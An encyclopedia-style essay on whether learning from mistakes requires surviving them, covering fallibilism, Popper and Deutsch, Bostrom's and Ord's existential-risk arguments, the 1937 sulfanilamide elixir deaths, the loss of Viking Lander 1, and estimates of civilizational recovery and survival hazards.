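# Irrecoverable errors: whether learning from mistakes presupposes surviving them

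## Learning from mistakes, and the mistakes nobody survives

An irrecoverable error is a mistake that leaves nobody able to make good the loss or try again. Such errors are a problem for the widely held view that knowledge and institutions improve when people try something, find out what is wrong with it and replace it with something better, because this process requires somebody to survive the mistake. In recent decades, philosophers who study human extinction have argued that humanity can now make mistakes that would leave nobody to learn from them, and that a civilization that hopes to last must avoid such mistakes without ever having made one. Critics answer that such dangers are hard to foresee, that more knowledge is the best protection against them, and that a safeguard placed beyond criticism can itself be a grave mistake.

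American drug law provides a well-documented example of an ordinary mistake, one that somebody survives and corrects. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had safely given as tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the firm's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance before the company shipped it all over the country. Nobody tested it for toxicity, and the law did not require such a test.

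Deaths followed within weeks. Doctors in Tulsa reported them to the American Medical Association on October 11. The association's laboratory isolated the poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to trace the bottles. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). A bill to replace the 1906 drug statute had been stalled in Congress for five years, and it passed because of the public outcry over the elixir, according to the FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. Ballentine adds that the new controls spared the United States, 25 years later, a disaster like the one thalidomide caused in Germany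 and England.

None of this helped the people who drank the elixir. Chemists, inspectors and legislators corrected the mistake, and they could do so because they had not been poisoned.

Some of those involved in the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, worried that the explosion might set off a runaway chain reaction and ignite the atmosphere. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) counts the test as the first man-made risk to the whole human future. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people who ran the test had to act on what they knew then. If the worry had been right, the builders of the bomb would have made much the same sort of mistake as Massengill's chemist, a false belief about what a new combination of materials would do. But no doctor would have been alive to report the deaths.

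### Fallibilism and the case for trial and error

This second case poses a problem for a tradition that begins from fallibilism, the thesis that no belief ever has conclusive justification. The nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word. However good the evidence and however carefully a person has weighed it, some room for rational doubt remains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* explains that the thesis concerns the support people have for their beliefs, and that it is easy to overstate. A fallibilist does not hold that all beliefs are false, or even that any particular one is. Nor need a fallibilist be a skeptic, someone who denies that people know anything; most epistemologists accept fallibilism and reject skepticism. Rescher's *Fallibilism* (1998) similarly says that scientific knowledge is available but always provisional.

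Fallibilism applies even to mathematics. Two and two could not have failed to make four, but a person may believe that they make four because an unreliable teacher said so, or because of a proof with many steps, and a person who forms beliefs in those ways will sometimes form false ones. So the fallibilist locates the weakness in how the belief was formed. The same is true of a calculation that a bomb will not ignite the air. The laws of physics may make the conclusion necessary, but the physicist who reached it could still have left out a term.

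If nobody can certify an idea in advance, a natural policy is to try it where failure is tolerable, watch what happens and revise. This is the core of trial and error as an account of progress, and it appeals because it requires so little foresight. Scientists need not know beforehand which theory is true, as long as experiments can expose the false ones. Engineers load prototypes until they break, and when a finished structure fails they change how they design the next. In politics, the equivalent is the power to repeal a harmful law or vote out the government that passed it. Karl Popper gave this way of thinking its most influential philosophical form, for both science and politics. American drug law fits it fairly well. The statute of 1906 was a trial, the elixir exposed one of its faults, Congress replaced it in 1938, and after thalidomide Congress amended the replacement in 1962.

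The elixir also shows how wasteful trial and error can be when people practice it badly. People can learn by trial and error without a full-scale disaster. Ballentine notes that a few simple tests on animals would have revealed the poison, and so would reading the medical journals. The firm's owner was therefore wrong to maintain that nobody could have foreseen the result. The system of drug control that came out of the disaster was an attempt to find such faults before they harmed patients.

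Fallibilism alone does not justify trial and error. The policy also requires that a mistake leave us able to correct it, a premise its advocates often leave unstated because it is so obviously true in most of life. But if any belief may be false, so may the belief that we could recover if a given trial failed. Our fallibility is a reason to prefer experiment to confident prediction, but it is also a reason to worry about experiments whose failure would be final.

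### Bostrom's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned that worry into a general claim in a 2002 paper. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. He called a risk endurable if its victims could recover from the damage or find ways of coping with it, and terminal if it would annihilate them or cripple them irreversibly. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, would count as globally endurable, though he noted that this does not make either acceptable. Genocide is local in scope but terminal for the people who suffer it. He defined existential risks as those that are both global and terminal.

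Nick Bostrom wrote, "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error." He argued that the reactive approach, which is to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, is unworkable when the damage leaves no chance to learn. He proposed a proactive approach instead, which requires the foresight to anticipate new types of threat and a willingness to act decisively against them. It also requires bearing the moral and economic costs of acting before any disaster has shown that the action was justified.

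He had another reason to distrust ordinary caution. Human attitudes to danger, he argued, were shaped by long experience of dangerous animals, hostile tribes, poisonous foods, earthquakes, droughts, epidemics, car accidents, two world wars and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal. Disasters of these types have happened many times, and each time enough people survived to adjust their habits. Even the worst were, in his phrase, "mere ripples" for the species as a whole. Humanity has never experienced an existential catastrophe, so he expected both people's sense of fear and the institutions that grew out of the older dangers to be poorly matched to the new ones.

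Bostrom's remark that there is "no opportunity to learn from errors" fits extinction better than it fits the other outcomes he counts as existential risks. Nobody can, as a matter of logic, learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone. But his definition of existential risk also includes outcomes that people survive, such as a stable worldwide tyranny that permanently closes off the future. People under such a regime might understand what had gone wrong and when. They would have learned from the error but be unable to do anything about it.

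The claim about habits is a historical conjecture, and the drug controls of 1938 are some evidence against it. They were a response to a poisonous solvent, but they later stopped a drug with quite different dangers, so a rule learned from one disaster can sometimes guard against a worse one of the same kind. Bostrom himself allows for a similar case, in which impacts by small meteors help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. But he thought that most of the serious existential risks have no such milder precedent. How much survivable mistakes can teach about unsurvivable ones therefore depends on the danger.

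Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, took up the argument for a wider audience in *The Precipice* (2020). He writes that existential risks call for "foresight rather than trial and error" and that, without second chances, institutions have to prevent every such catastrophe, across the whole of the future. One of his examples suggests how far actual institutions have been from that standard. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a US warship was dropping depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which was out of radio contact and whose crew did not know whether war had begun. Its captain ordered the men to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire. But B-59 happened to be carrying the commander of the flotilla, Vasili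 Arkhipov, whose consent was also necessary, and he refused. Ord grants that nobody knows precisely what a launch would have led to. Still, the crew survived because Arkhipov happened to be posted on their submarine, so their survival is poor evidence that the safeguards were good.

### Catastrophe, security and open-endedness

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An existential risk is the danger of one. Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and a dystopia with no way out as existential catastrophes. Because the loss must be permanent, a new dark age that lasted a thousand years and then ended would not count, however terrible it was.

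Ord uses the term "existential security" for the condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". He divides the task of reaching it into getting humanity out of immediate danger, which he likens to fighting the latest fire, and changing norms and institutions so that fire never again poses a serious threat. The risk need not fall to zero, a goal he considers impossible and perhaps counterproductive to pursue. Humanity also need not foresee every future danger now, provided it takes new ones seriously from their onset. Aird (2020), in *What is existential security*, points out that Ord's slogan, to make it impossible to fail, overstates this. Aird interprets existential security as a low total risk across all time. This is stricter than a low risk this year, because even a very small yearly risk, if it never shrinks, makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long enough future.

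An open-ended civilization treats all its knowledge and institutions as improvable and aims at no final state. The physicist David Deutsch defends a similar idea. Brain Pickings' *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), a review of his book of the same name, summarizes his view that progress need not end in either catastrophe or completion. Eliason's reading notes quote a passage in which Deutsch writes that people survive "by solving each problem as it comes up". This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's verdict on the reactive approach unless a problem can come up before it does its damage.

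Security and open-endedness can conflict, because the most obvious way to prevent a fatal discovery is to stop people from making discoveries. But Bostrom lists a world government or other static social order that permanently halts technological progress among the existential risks, since it too would cut off most of what humanity could become. On his account, then, a civilization that permanently halted progress to protect itself would still suffer a catastrophe, though a slower one.

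### Three separate disputes

Arguments about irrecoverable error often mix a logical question, a forecast and a proposal. The logical question is whether somebody must survive an error for it to be corrected. The answer seems obvious, but it is less obvious who must survive, and in what condition. Massengill's chemist killed himself after learning what his mixture had done, and others corrected the error. If a war destroyed industrial civilization and left scattered survivors with good records, their descendants might rebuild it centuries later and avoid the old mistake, or they might find that their ancestors had used up the coal and ores needed to rebuild.

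People cannot learn from an error that kills them all, but that does not show whether such errors lie ahead or whether anyone can foresee them. Someone could accept the point and still think that no foreseeable technology could kill everyone. The two best-known opposing arguments are the first-critical-try argument and the vulnerable world hypothesis. The first-critical-try argument is that some undertakings, usually illustrated by creating a superhuman artificial intelligence, must succeed on the first attempt whose failure would be fatal, because nobody would be left to try again. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) presents as an open question the hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world order changes greatly.

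The proposal is that such errors call for fixed safeguards, meaning rules or capacities that a society deliberately exempts from ordinary trial and error. One can accept the forecast and still reject this proposal. Perhaps nobody can list the fatal errors well enough to know what to guard against, in which case it might be better to build a general ability to absorb harm and recover. Fallibilism also applies to safeguards. The drug controls of 1938 worked against thalidomide, and Congress still found reason to amend them. A safeguard that nobody may amend cannot be corrected in this way, so its defenders have to show that the risk of allowing changes is greater than the risk of having designed it wrongly.

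## What error correction requires

The philosopher Karl Popper based his theory of knowledge on trial and error. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he described his essays as variations on "one very simple theme", that we can learn from our mistakes. The philosopher Deborah Mayo remarks in *Learning from Error* that few people would dispute this, but complains that epistemologists have never seriously explored which kinds of mistakes matter. One difference between mistakes is whether they leave anybody in a position to learn from them, and Popper's account helps explain what that position involves.

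### Popper on science and politics

However many sunrises people have seen, it does not follow logically that the sun will rise tomorrow. Philosophers had long looked for some weaker sense in which past cases justify a general theory, but Popper concluded that theories have no such justification and do not need one. David Deutsch, who adopted Popper's philosophy, explained the alternative in an interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*. Anyone may bring any conjecture into science. Scientists drop it once somebody has criticized it successfully, and a theory that survives criticism is still a conjecture.

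Popper thought that all living things solve problems in roughly this way, and he titled a late collection of essays *All Life is Problem Solving* (1999). In a passage that appears in The New York Review of Books, he describes even an amoeba as making "testing movements" to escape from trouble. But an amoeba that guesses wrong may die. People can put a guess into words, outside their own bodies, where others can criticize it. In his 1965 lecture "Of Clouds and Clocks", Popper said that this allows our hypotheses to "die in our stead".

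Popper reasoned about politics in the same way. Plato had wanted to find just and virtuous rulers. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Trial and Error*, Popper replied that the point was to prevent bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. On this view, voters will sometimes choose badly, but democracy is still justified because they can remove the government without killing anybody. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books writes that citizens can replace a government through critical discussion, much as scientists replace a hypothesis.

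In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper also argued that reformers should proceed piecemeal. A reformer who changes one institution at a time can compare the result with what she expected. A planner who remakes a whole society at once changes so many things that nobody can tell which change caused which result. Such a plan also needs a powerful central authority, and people who live under one are often afraid to report that its policies are failing. Popper recommended small steps because people can see their faults, trace them to a cause and correct them, and not only because small steps do less harm.

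### Deutsch's rule

Deutsch extended this account in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) from a theory of science and politics to a theory of progress in general. *'Deutsch Explains' misquotes David Deutsch (4)* (Hackethal, 2024) reproduces a passage in which he writes that the only way of making progress is "conjecture and criticism". In a later essay, Deutsch (2019) explains that there are always many more ways of being wrong than of being right, so most guesses are wrong at first, and an ability that relies on guessing is of little use unless it includes a way to correct them.

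He therefore proposes to judge institutions, plans and ways of life by how well they correct mistakes. In the passage that appears in Kagach's *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, he mentions removing bad policies and leaders, replacing bad explanations, and "recovering from disasters". Like Popper, he does not aim at a final state. When Horgan asked him in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* to describe his utopia, he answered that he opposed utopianism and that progress comes only through piecemeal, tentative improvements.

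Deutsch's best-known moral rule comes from "A Dream of Socrates", chapter 10 of the book. Chartable's *Do Not Destroy The Means of Error Correction* places the rule in an imagined conversation between Socrates and the god Hermes. In Quotewise's wording, Deutsch asks whether "the moral imperative not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" could be the only one, with the rest of morality following from it.

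The rule follows easily from fallibilism. If any of our moral beliefs may be wrong, we need to be able to discover which ones are, whatever we happen to believe. A socialist and a libertarian who each admit they might be mistaken both have a reason to keep the press free. One can accept this rule and still reject the claim that no other moral rule is basic, which is much harder to defend. Tormenting an animal in private seems wrong, even though it does no damage to newspapers, laboratories or courts.

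### Four conditions

Correcting an error means finding that a belief, practice or device is mistaken and replacing it with a better one. Nobody can find an error unless it leaves a noticeable trace, such as a death, a failed prediction or a contradiction in a proof. The elixir of 1937 left an obvious trace because people died soon after taking the new medicine. If the solvent had instead slightly raised the rate of a common cancer thirty years later, doctors might never have connected the two. Popper objects to wholesale planning partly because the planner can see that something went wrong but cannot tell what. In the passage on fallibilism that Eliason copied out, Deutsch hopes that people will one day find mistakes in ideas that no one questions today.

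A corrector must also survive to notice the trace and respond to it, whether that is a person, a laboratory, a legislature or a mechanism inside a person. Deutsch told Cowen (2021) that people are "error-correcting entities", so it would take more than one stray cosmic ray in the brain to reverse a decision. But people can be alive and still unable to correct an error. According to a reader's online summary, *The Beginning of Infinity — Notes and Review*, the static societies Deutsch describes last because taboos keep their ideas from changing. He contrasts ideas that spread because people can criticize them with ideas that spread by disabling people's critical faculties. A static society may have many healthy members, but if none of them can question a harmful custom, it has no corrector for that custom.

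The corrector then needs the means to act and enough time. In 1937 the Food and Drug Administration had inspectors who could trace the bottles of elixir, and tracing them was worthwhile because patients had not yet drunk most of it. Some corrections take far longer. Deutsch gave Walker the example of people's willingness to live next door to someone of another race, which he estimated offhand had risen from about 20 percent to 95 percent in a generation. A society that can correct its prejudices over thirty years could still be much too slow to deal with a danger that does its damage in five.

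This condition also limits what follows from Deutsch's optimism. He told Horgan that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge and that only the laws of physics put insuperable limits on creating more of it. If he is right, people can eventually discover how to deal with any danger that physics allows them to deal with, but they may not discover it in time. Deutsch seems to accept this. In another passage that Kagach quotes, he describes an open-ended journey whose every step "is unsustainable until it is redeemed by the next". A society on that journey must find each new solution before its present arrangement fails.

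Finally, someone must be able either to undo the damage or to try again. A historian who deletes the draft of a book and then recovers it from a backup has undone the damage. Nobody could bring back the people the elixir killed, but other chemists could make other medicines, and Congress could write a better law for them to follow. If neither is possible, understanding the mistake is of no use. This would be the case under a permanent tyranny, which Bostrom counts among the existential risks.

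Even when a mistake meets all these conditions, people may fail to correct it. Deutsch and the physicist Bryce DeWitt once visited Popper to tell him that he had misunderstood quantum theory. Popper listened closely, asked the right questions and said that he would have to make a radical change to a book that was already in press. When the book came out, it contained his original view. Deutsch told Walker that he supposed Popper had thought it over and decided that his visitors had no point. Whoever was right about the physics, someone kept a mistaken view despite hearing the objections and having plenty of time to reconsider.

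### Who has to survive

The claim that people can learn only from the mistakes they survive is false as stated, though it is a natural summary of much of this.

Some mistakes are corrected before they do harm. If an engineer finds a miscalculation that would have brought down a bridge, and fixes it before construction, there is no collapse for her to survive. Her error was an error in thought, a false belief on which nobody had yet acted. It would have become an error in action if the builders had followed her drawings. Popper said that our hypotheses can die in our place, and here only the belief is lost. If Massengill's chemist had read the medical journals first, he would have learned that the solvent was poisonous without any customers dying from it.

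So a belief can still be corrected even if acting on it would be fatal. People can reject a plan that would kill them all if they find the flaw before carrying it out. This only partly solves the problem, because somebody has to think of the right criticism in time, and a calculation that suggests the plan is safe may itself contain a mistake.

Other people can also learn from an error that kills the person who made it. If a man eats a poisonous mushroom and his neighbors see what happened, they learn something about which mushrooms to avoid. There are neighbors left to use that knowledge because the whole village did not eat the same meal.

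Natural selection is a more extreme case. *Popper's Darwinian Analogy* (Nanay, 2011) describes it as a repeated cycle in which organisms produce offspring that vary, and some variants then survive and reproduce better than others. Selection need not kill, as Nanay points out, because it is enough that some organisms leave fewer offspring. But it often does kill, and after many cycles the population is better adapted to its surroundings even though the members that failed have learned nothing.

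Popper spent decades comparing this process with science, but the two differ in how they respond to error. He at first took both mutations and scientific conjectures to be random. Nanay argues that Popper changed his mind about conjectures during the 1960s, probably under the influence of Imre Lakatos and other philosophers around him. Lakatos had pointed out that scientists revise a theory in the light of objections to it, so the next version depends on what went wrong with the last. In a note to "Of Clouds and Clocks", Popper wrote that the trials are not completely random, because the organism "is constantly learning from its mistakes" and sets up controls that suppress some possible trials. On the standard view, mutations are not guided by earlier failures, so the same lethal mutation can turn up in generation after generation.

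Selection is error correction only in a loose sense, because nobody finds out that anything was mistaken. But it shows that failure can lead to improvement even when those who fail die, as long as others were different enough, or lucky enough, to escape. Selection could not improve a population in which every member had the same fatal weakness.

The original saying holds when only the one who made the mistake could correct it. If someone accidentally poisons a village's only well and everyone drinks from it that day, no villager is left to learn from the mistake, though outsiders might. Humanity has no known outsiders, so if one decision exposes every person to the same fatal danger, humanity is in the position of the mushroom eater with nobody watching.

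For a mistake to be corrected, some person, group or organism must still be able to correct it afterward, but this need not be the one that made it. An error in thought meets this requirement automatically because nobody has acted on it yet. Whether an error in action is final depends partly on who else is there to correct it. When a firm goes bankrupt and closes, for example, its competitors can still learn from its mistakes.

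This is a claim about when correction is possible, not about which losses are acceptable. Readers of Deutsch have disagreed over a similar point. In the LessWrong discussion of *Book Review*, a post about his book, one commenter wondered whether Deutsch's view implies that almost nothing matters except the great transitions that make unlimited progress possible. Another replied that this "grossly misinterprets" Deutsch, who, on this commenter's account, believes in individual rights and thinks it wrong to cut off the means of creating knowledge at any level, whether a person, an institution or a nation. The second reading fits the rule better, because each person who dies was a means of correcting mistakes, even if other people survive.

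### Mistakes that end correction

Popper and Deutsch are known for welcoming mistakes, but both treat as special those that remove the means of correcting them. In Popper's political version, voters can repeal a bad tax at the next opportunity, but if they elect a party that abolishes elections, they cannot vote to bring elections back. For this reason Popper, who generally opposed political violence, argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that it was justified under a tyranny that makes peaceful reform impossible, and then only to make such reform possible. He also thought it justified in defending a democratic constitution against attack. He made no such exception for bad policies, however bad, because a democracy can deal with those peacefully.

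Deutsch's rule covers more than constitutions. It would also forbid burning the only copy of a scientific record, or raising children so that they cannot question what they have learned. People remain alive under Popper's tyranny and in Deutsch's static society, which suggests that both writers thought correction could end without death. Extinction ends it more completely, and Deutsch's rule covers that too, because people do the correcting.

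He thinks such dangers are real. When Horgan asked what worried him most about the world, he answered that people with "evil ideologies" might hold weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody had a plan for defending others against them. Somebody who uses such a weapon to destroy a civilization knowingly breaks the rule. It is harder to see how the rule could guide people who do not know that their actions would destroy the means of correction. Those who feared in 1945 that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere did not want to do that, and they could not have learned from the rule whether the test was safe.

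## What makes an error irrecoverable

Many permanent losses are not irrecoverable errors, because someone can still try again. When the dodo died out in the seventeenth century, nobody could bring it back, but people could still learn from its fate and protect other birds. Bostrom counts even threats to the biodiversity of the whole planet as endurable.

The size of a disaster does not determine whether people can recover from it either. Europe recovered from the Black Death, one of the worst disasters on record, which killed between 23 and 60 percent of its population, according to a draft on recovery from collapse by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. The survivors were left with up to twice the resources they had before, and some scholars count the high wages that followed among the causes of the Industrial Revolution. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes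 seem unlikely to kill us all*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that human extinction would be a much greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99 percent of people, because it would also mean the loss of all future generations.

People can recover from an error even if they are slow to notice it. Astronomers placed the earth at the center of the universe for well over a thousand years and then corrected the mistake. Delay is dangerous only if the damage keeps growing or people lose the means of repair in the meantime.

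### Irrecoverable for whom

An error can be irrecoverable for a person or a society but not for the larger group they belong to. Bostrom gives a life sentence and a permanent, severe brain injury as examples of terminal outcomes for one person, but the person's family and country go on. Many societies have collapsed and never recovered. Rodriguez points out that humanity as a whole has still been very resilient, partly because it has consisted of many different groups spread over the planet.

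Whether an error is irrecoverable also depends on what people were trying to do. NASA's Viking Lander 1 had been photographing the same scene once every Martian year so that scientists could see how the wind moved dust around. When NASA lost the lander in 1982, it lost any chance of getting the later pictures in that series. The loss ended the series and the mission, but NASA could still build other spacecraft to explore Mars, and it has since landed several rovers there.

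Writers on existential risk need some view of what humanity stands to lose. For Bostrom, that includes the chance to develop into "posthumanity", a society of people with much greater capacities and much longer lives. Someone who does not share that hope could agree with him that extinction would be a catastrophe and still deny that a future of ordinary human beings would be one.

### How humanity could lose the ability to correct a mistake

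The simplest way for an error to be irrecoverable is for it to kill everyone. Bostrom calls a sudden extinction a "bang". An error could also make civilization collapse and leave survivors who can never rebuild it. This would be one kind of "crunch", his term for outcomes in which human life continues but its development is permanently thwarted.

Another possibility is lock-in, in which a bad social order becomes so secure that nobody can ever change it. Past tyrannies have ended when a ruler died without a capable successor, when subjects rebelled or when foreign armies invaded. A locked-in order would have to prevent all of these forever. No clear historical example exists, so people who fear lock-in have to argue that new conditions would prevent tyrannies from ending in these ways. A single world government would have no foreign enemies, for instance, and might use better surveillance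 to find every rebel. A skeptic can answer with Popper's point about central planners. A government that frightens people out of reporting its failures will keep repeating them, and may eventually bring itself down. That is a reason to doubt that any tyranny could last forever, but the people living under one might not survive its fall, or might be left unable to build something better.

A worldwide tyranny would need advanced technology and extensive organization, and a severe collapse would destroy both. So lock-in and collapse are unlikely to happen together, but a civilization that rebuilt itself could still fall under a permanent tyranny later.

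Finally, people may survive with their knowledge and institutions largely intact but destroy the one mechanism they need to correct a particular mistake, as NASA's engineers did with Viking Lander 1.

### The loss of Viking Lander 1

The Viking 1 lander reached Mars on July 20, 1976. It was expected to work for 90 days, and six years later it was still sending pictures and weather data. Nobody could go and repair it, but engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California could change its programs by radio. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) describes how they lost that ability.

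By January 1982, three of the lander's four batteries were losing their capacity to store energy. The engineers reconditioned them, but in one case 80 percent of the improvement had disappeared four months later. That August, battery experts recommended a new routine, which included discharging the batteries to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. In November the engineers transmitted instructions for the new routine, but they never received the lander's next scheduled signal.

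The engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. Within about a week they realized that they had written the battery instructions into the part of the computer's memory that held the directions for pointing the antenna at Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through this antenna. The engineers now knew what correction to send, but the lander could receive it only through the antenna they had misdirected.

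They had installed a backup program in January 1982, in case the last receiver failed. If the lander received no commands for about two months, it would begin transmitting on its own. But this program used the same pointing directions, so it could not help once those were gone.

The engineers spent months trying to restore contact. They worked out where the antenna might now be pointing and transmitted at high power, hoping that enough of the signal would reach it from the side. Three of their early transmissions were useless because somebody had left out a required sequence of bits. They noticed the omission and could correct it in later transmissions because the mistake was on Earth. They also wrote new software to repeat long sets of commands automatically, and sent hundreds of commands over two sessions in February 1983. They never regained contact, and the project ended the mission in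 March.

JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) was slightly more cautious, saying that contact "probably cannot be achieved" and that engineers would listen once more in May. The overwritten memory is the best explanation, but it remains an inference because nobody has been able to examine the lander, and Mudgway mentions other possible faults, including a computer that had switched itself off. "Probably" was also appropriate because calling an error irrecoverable means predicting that no later attempt will succeed, and the engineers made that prediction after they had run out of promising things to try.

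The Soviet Union lost a Mars probe in a similar way in 1988. Green's *Phobos 1 lost* explains that a typing error in one line of code turned a routine command into an order to shut down the system that kept the probe steady. The probe began to tumble and could no longer point its antenna at Earth. In both cases, the engineers could send corrections, but they could also send a command that made further corrections impossible.

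### Whether civilization would recover from collapse

If civilization would nearly always recover from a collapse, even a war or pandemic that killed most people would usually be recoverable. Otherwise, many more disasters would count as irrecoverable. Rodriguez has studied how likely civilization is to recover in unusual detail, and 80,000 Hours notes that she also did research for William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

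In one essay she asks whether a collapse would lead directly to extinction. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all of the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems at once for more than six months. She thinks it exceedingly unlikely that humanity would die out within about a generation if half the population died and the climate and infrastructure were unharmed. She still thinks it fairly unlikely if 99.99 percent died, leaving about 800,000 people, with extensive damage to infrastructure and a temporary change in climate. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

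Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and only one group large enough to reproduce would have to last. Suppose that 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates were independent, the chance of all of them dying out would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99 percent chance for each, it would be 45 percent, but she finds it hard to believe that a group that large would be so likely to die out.

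The calculation depends heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others'. A local drought would kill some groups and spare others, but a disease that reached every group, or a change in climate that ruined farming everywhere, could kill them all. Rodriguez acknowledges that her figures understate the danger if the groups' fates are linked. She also considers evidence that people cope badly without the systems they know. More than a hundred members of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting techniques that the Inuit had used there for millennia. But she estimates that the world still has between one and two billion subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food.

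Survivors might stay alive but never rebuild an industrial civilization. In her draft on recovery, Rodriguez is fairly confident that farming would return, because people in several parts of the world invented it separately once the climate became stable. Industry is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. It may have required a rare combination of conditions. But ideas and goods traveled so widely by then that other countries copied Britain before they had time to industrialize independently, so we would expect a single case even if the conditions were common. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrializing.

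With so little evidence, she guesses that farming societies would take about 10,000 years on average to industrialize, or 90,000 on more pessimistic assumptions. Survivors would have books, tools and abandoned machines to learn from, so she expects them to industrialize 3 to 90 times faster than humanity did the first time. That would take them 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic assumptions. She then puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes at 1 in 870,000 and concludes that the chance of recovery is between 97 and 99.99 percent.

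These percentages assume that industry will return if people survive long enough, and that only natural disasters could kill them first. The odds would be worse if some missing condition kept people at simple farming indefinitely, or if they fought another terrible war during the recovery. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong. She has since come to think permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because severe global warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder.

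Jehn (2024) reviews evidence from real declines. Most of the early societies in one sample took between 100 and 500 years to regain their population, and the longest decline lasted 2,000 years. Societies that declined more often tended to recover faster, and Jehn suggests that modern civilization might be slow to recover because it has had little practice. These declines give some general reason to expect recovery, but early societies had simpler things to rebuild. They also usually declined while other societies elsewhere remained intact, which might not be the case in a global collapse.

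The two sides may also mean different things by recovery. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* points out that writers rarely define the word, and proposes that a civilization has recovered when it regains the technology to cause its own collapse, even if it regains nothing else. By this definition, a civilization that recovers is immediately in danger of another collapse. It could also regain its weapons before the treaties and institutions that had restrained their use. Rodriguez's arguments make it likely that people would survive most collapses, and they give some reason to expect industry to return. They provide much less evidence about whether the new civilization would be as good as the old one at correcting its mistakes.

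### Slow losses

A civilization can also lose the chance to turn back without making any single fatal mistake. Bostrom calls one such outcome a "whimper", in which a technologically advanced civilization changes gradually until almost everything people value has gone. At some point the change becomes irreversible, but the step that makes it so may look no different from the ones before it. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that a certain kind of complexity can make a society fragile enough for catastrophe, and that such risks receive too little attention because a specific disaster is easier to imagine than many interacting failures.

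Something like this happened to Viking before the final command. One receiver failed and the batteries weakened. On Earth, NASA retired the computers that had sent commands automatically, so staff had to load the commands by hand, and experienced people left the project. The lander kept working throughout. Mudgway does not blame the staff changes for the loss, but if the first receiver had still worked, the misdirected antenna might not have been fatal.

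A civilization could likewise use up its means of recovery without noticing. People who burn the most accessible coal feel no less safe, because they have machines to dig for the rest, but survivors of a collapse might not have those machines. An industrial society might also adapt to warming that would be too severe for people who had to restart farming with hand tools. The same collapse could therefore be recoverable today but irrecoverable in two hundred years, even if nothing anyone would call a disaster happened in between.

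## The mathematics of survival and of learning when some mistakes are permanent

A civilization that risks an irrecoverable error in every century will almost certainly make one eventually, unless the risk keeps shrinking fast enough. How fast is enough has an exact answer. The hazard of a period is the chance of irrecoverable failure in that period, given survival until then. If the hazards of successive centuries are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is

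(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × ... × (1 − hₙ).

Each hazard is already conditional on survival so far, so the formula holds even if the dangers of different centuries are linked.

### When long survival is possible

The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the hazards add up to a finite number. The chance of surviving a century with hazard h is 1 − h, which is never larger than e^(−h), so the chance of surviving n centuries is at most e raised to minus the sum of their hazards. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival shrinks to zero.

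If the sum of the hazards is finite, then after some century the remaining hazards total less than one half. The chance of failing after that century cannot exceed this total, so people who survive it have a better than even chance of lasting forever. They have some chance of getting that far if no century up to then has a hazard of 100 percent.

Three cases show the difference this makes.

| Hazard per century | Sum of all hazards | Survival for 100 centuries | Survival for 10,000 centuries | Survival forever |
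|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, never changing | infinite | 37% | practically zero | zero |
| 10%, halving every century | 20% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% divided by the century's number | infinite | 59% | 37% | zero |

The last case is the least intuitive, because it shows that a falling risk is not enough for lasting survival. By the thousandth century the hazard is only 0.01 percent and still falling, so anyone alive then would have good reason to feel safe. But the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no upper limit, so the chance of survival keeps sinking toward zero, reaching about 24 percent after a million centuries.

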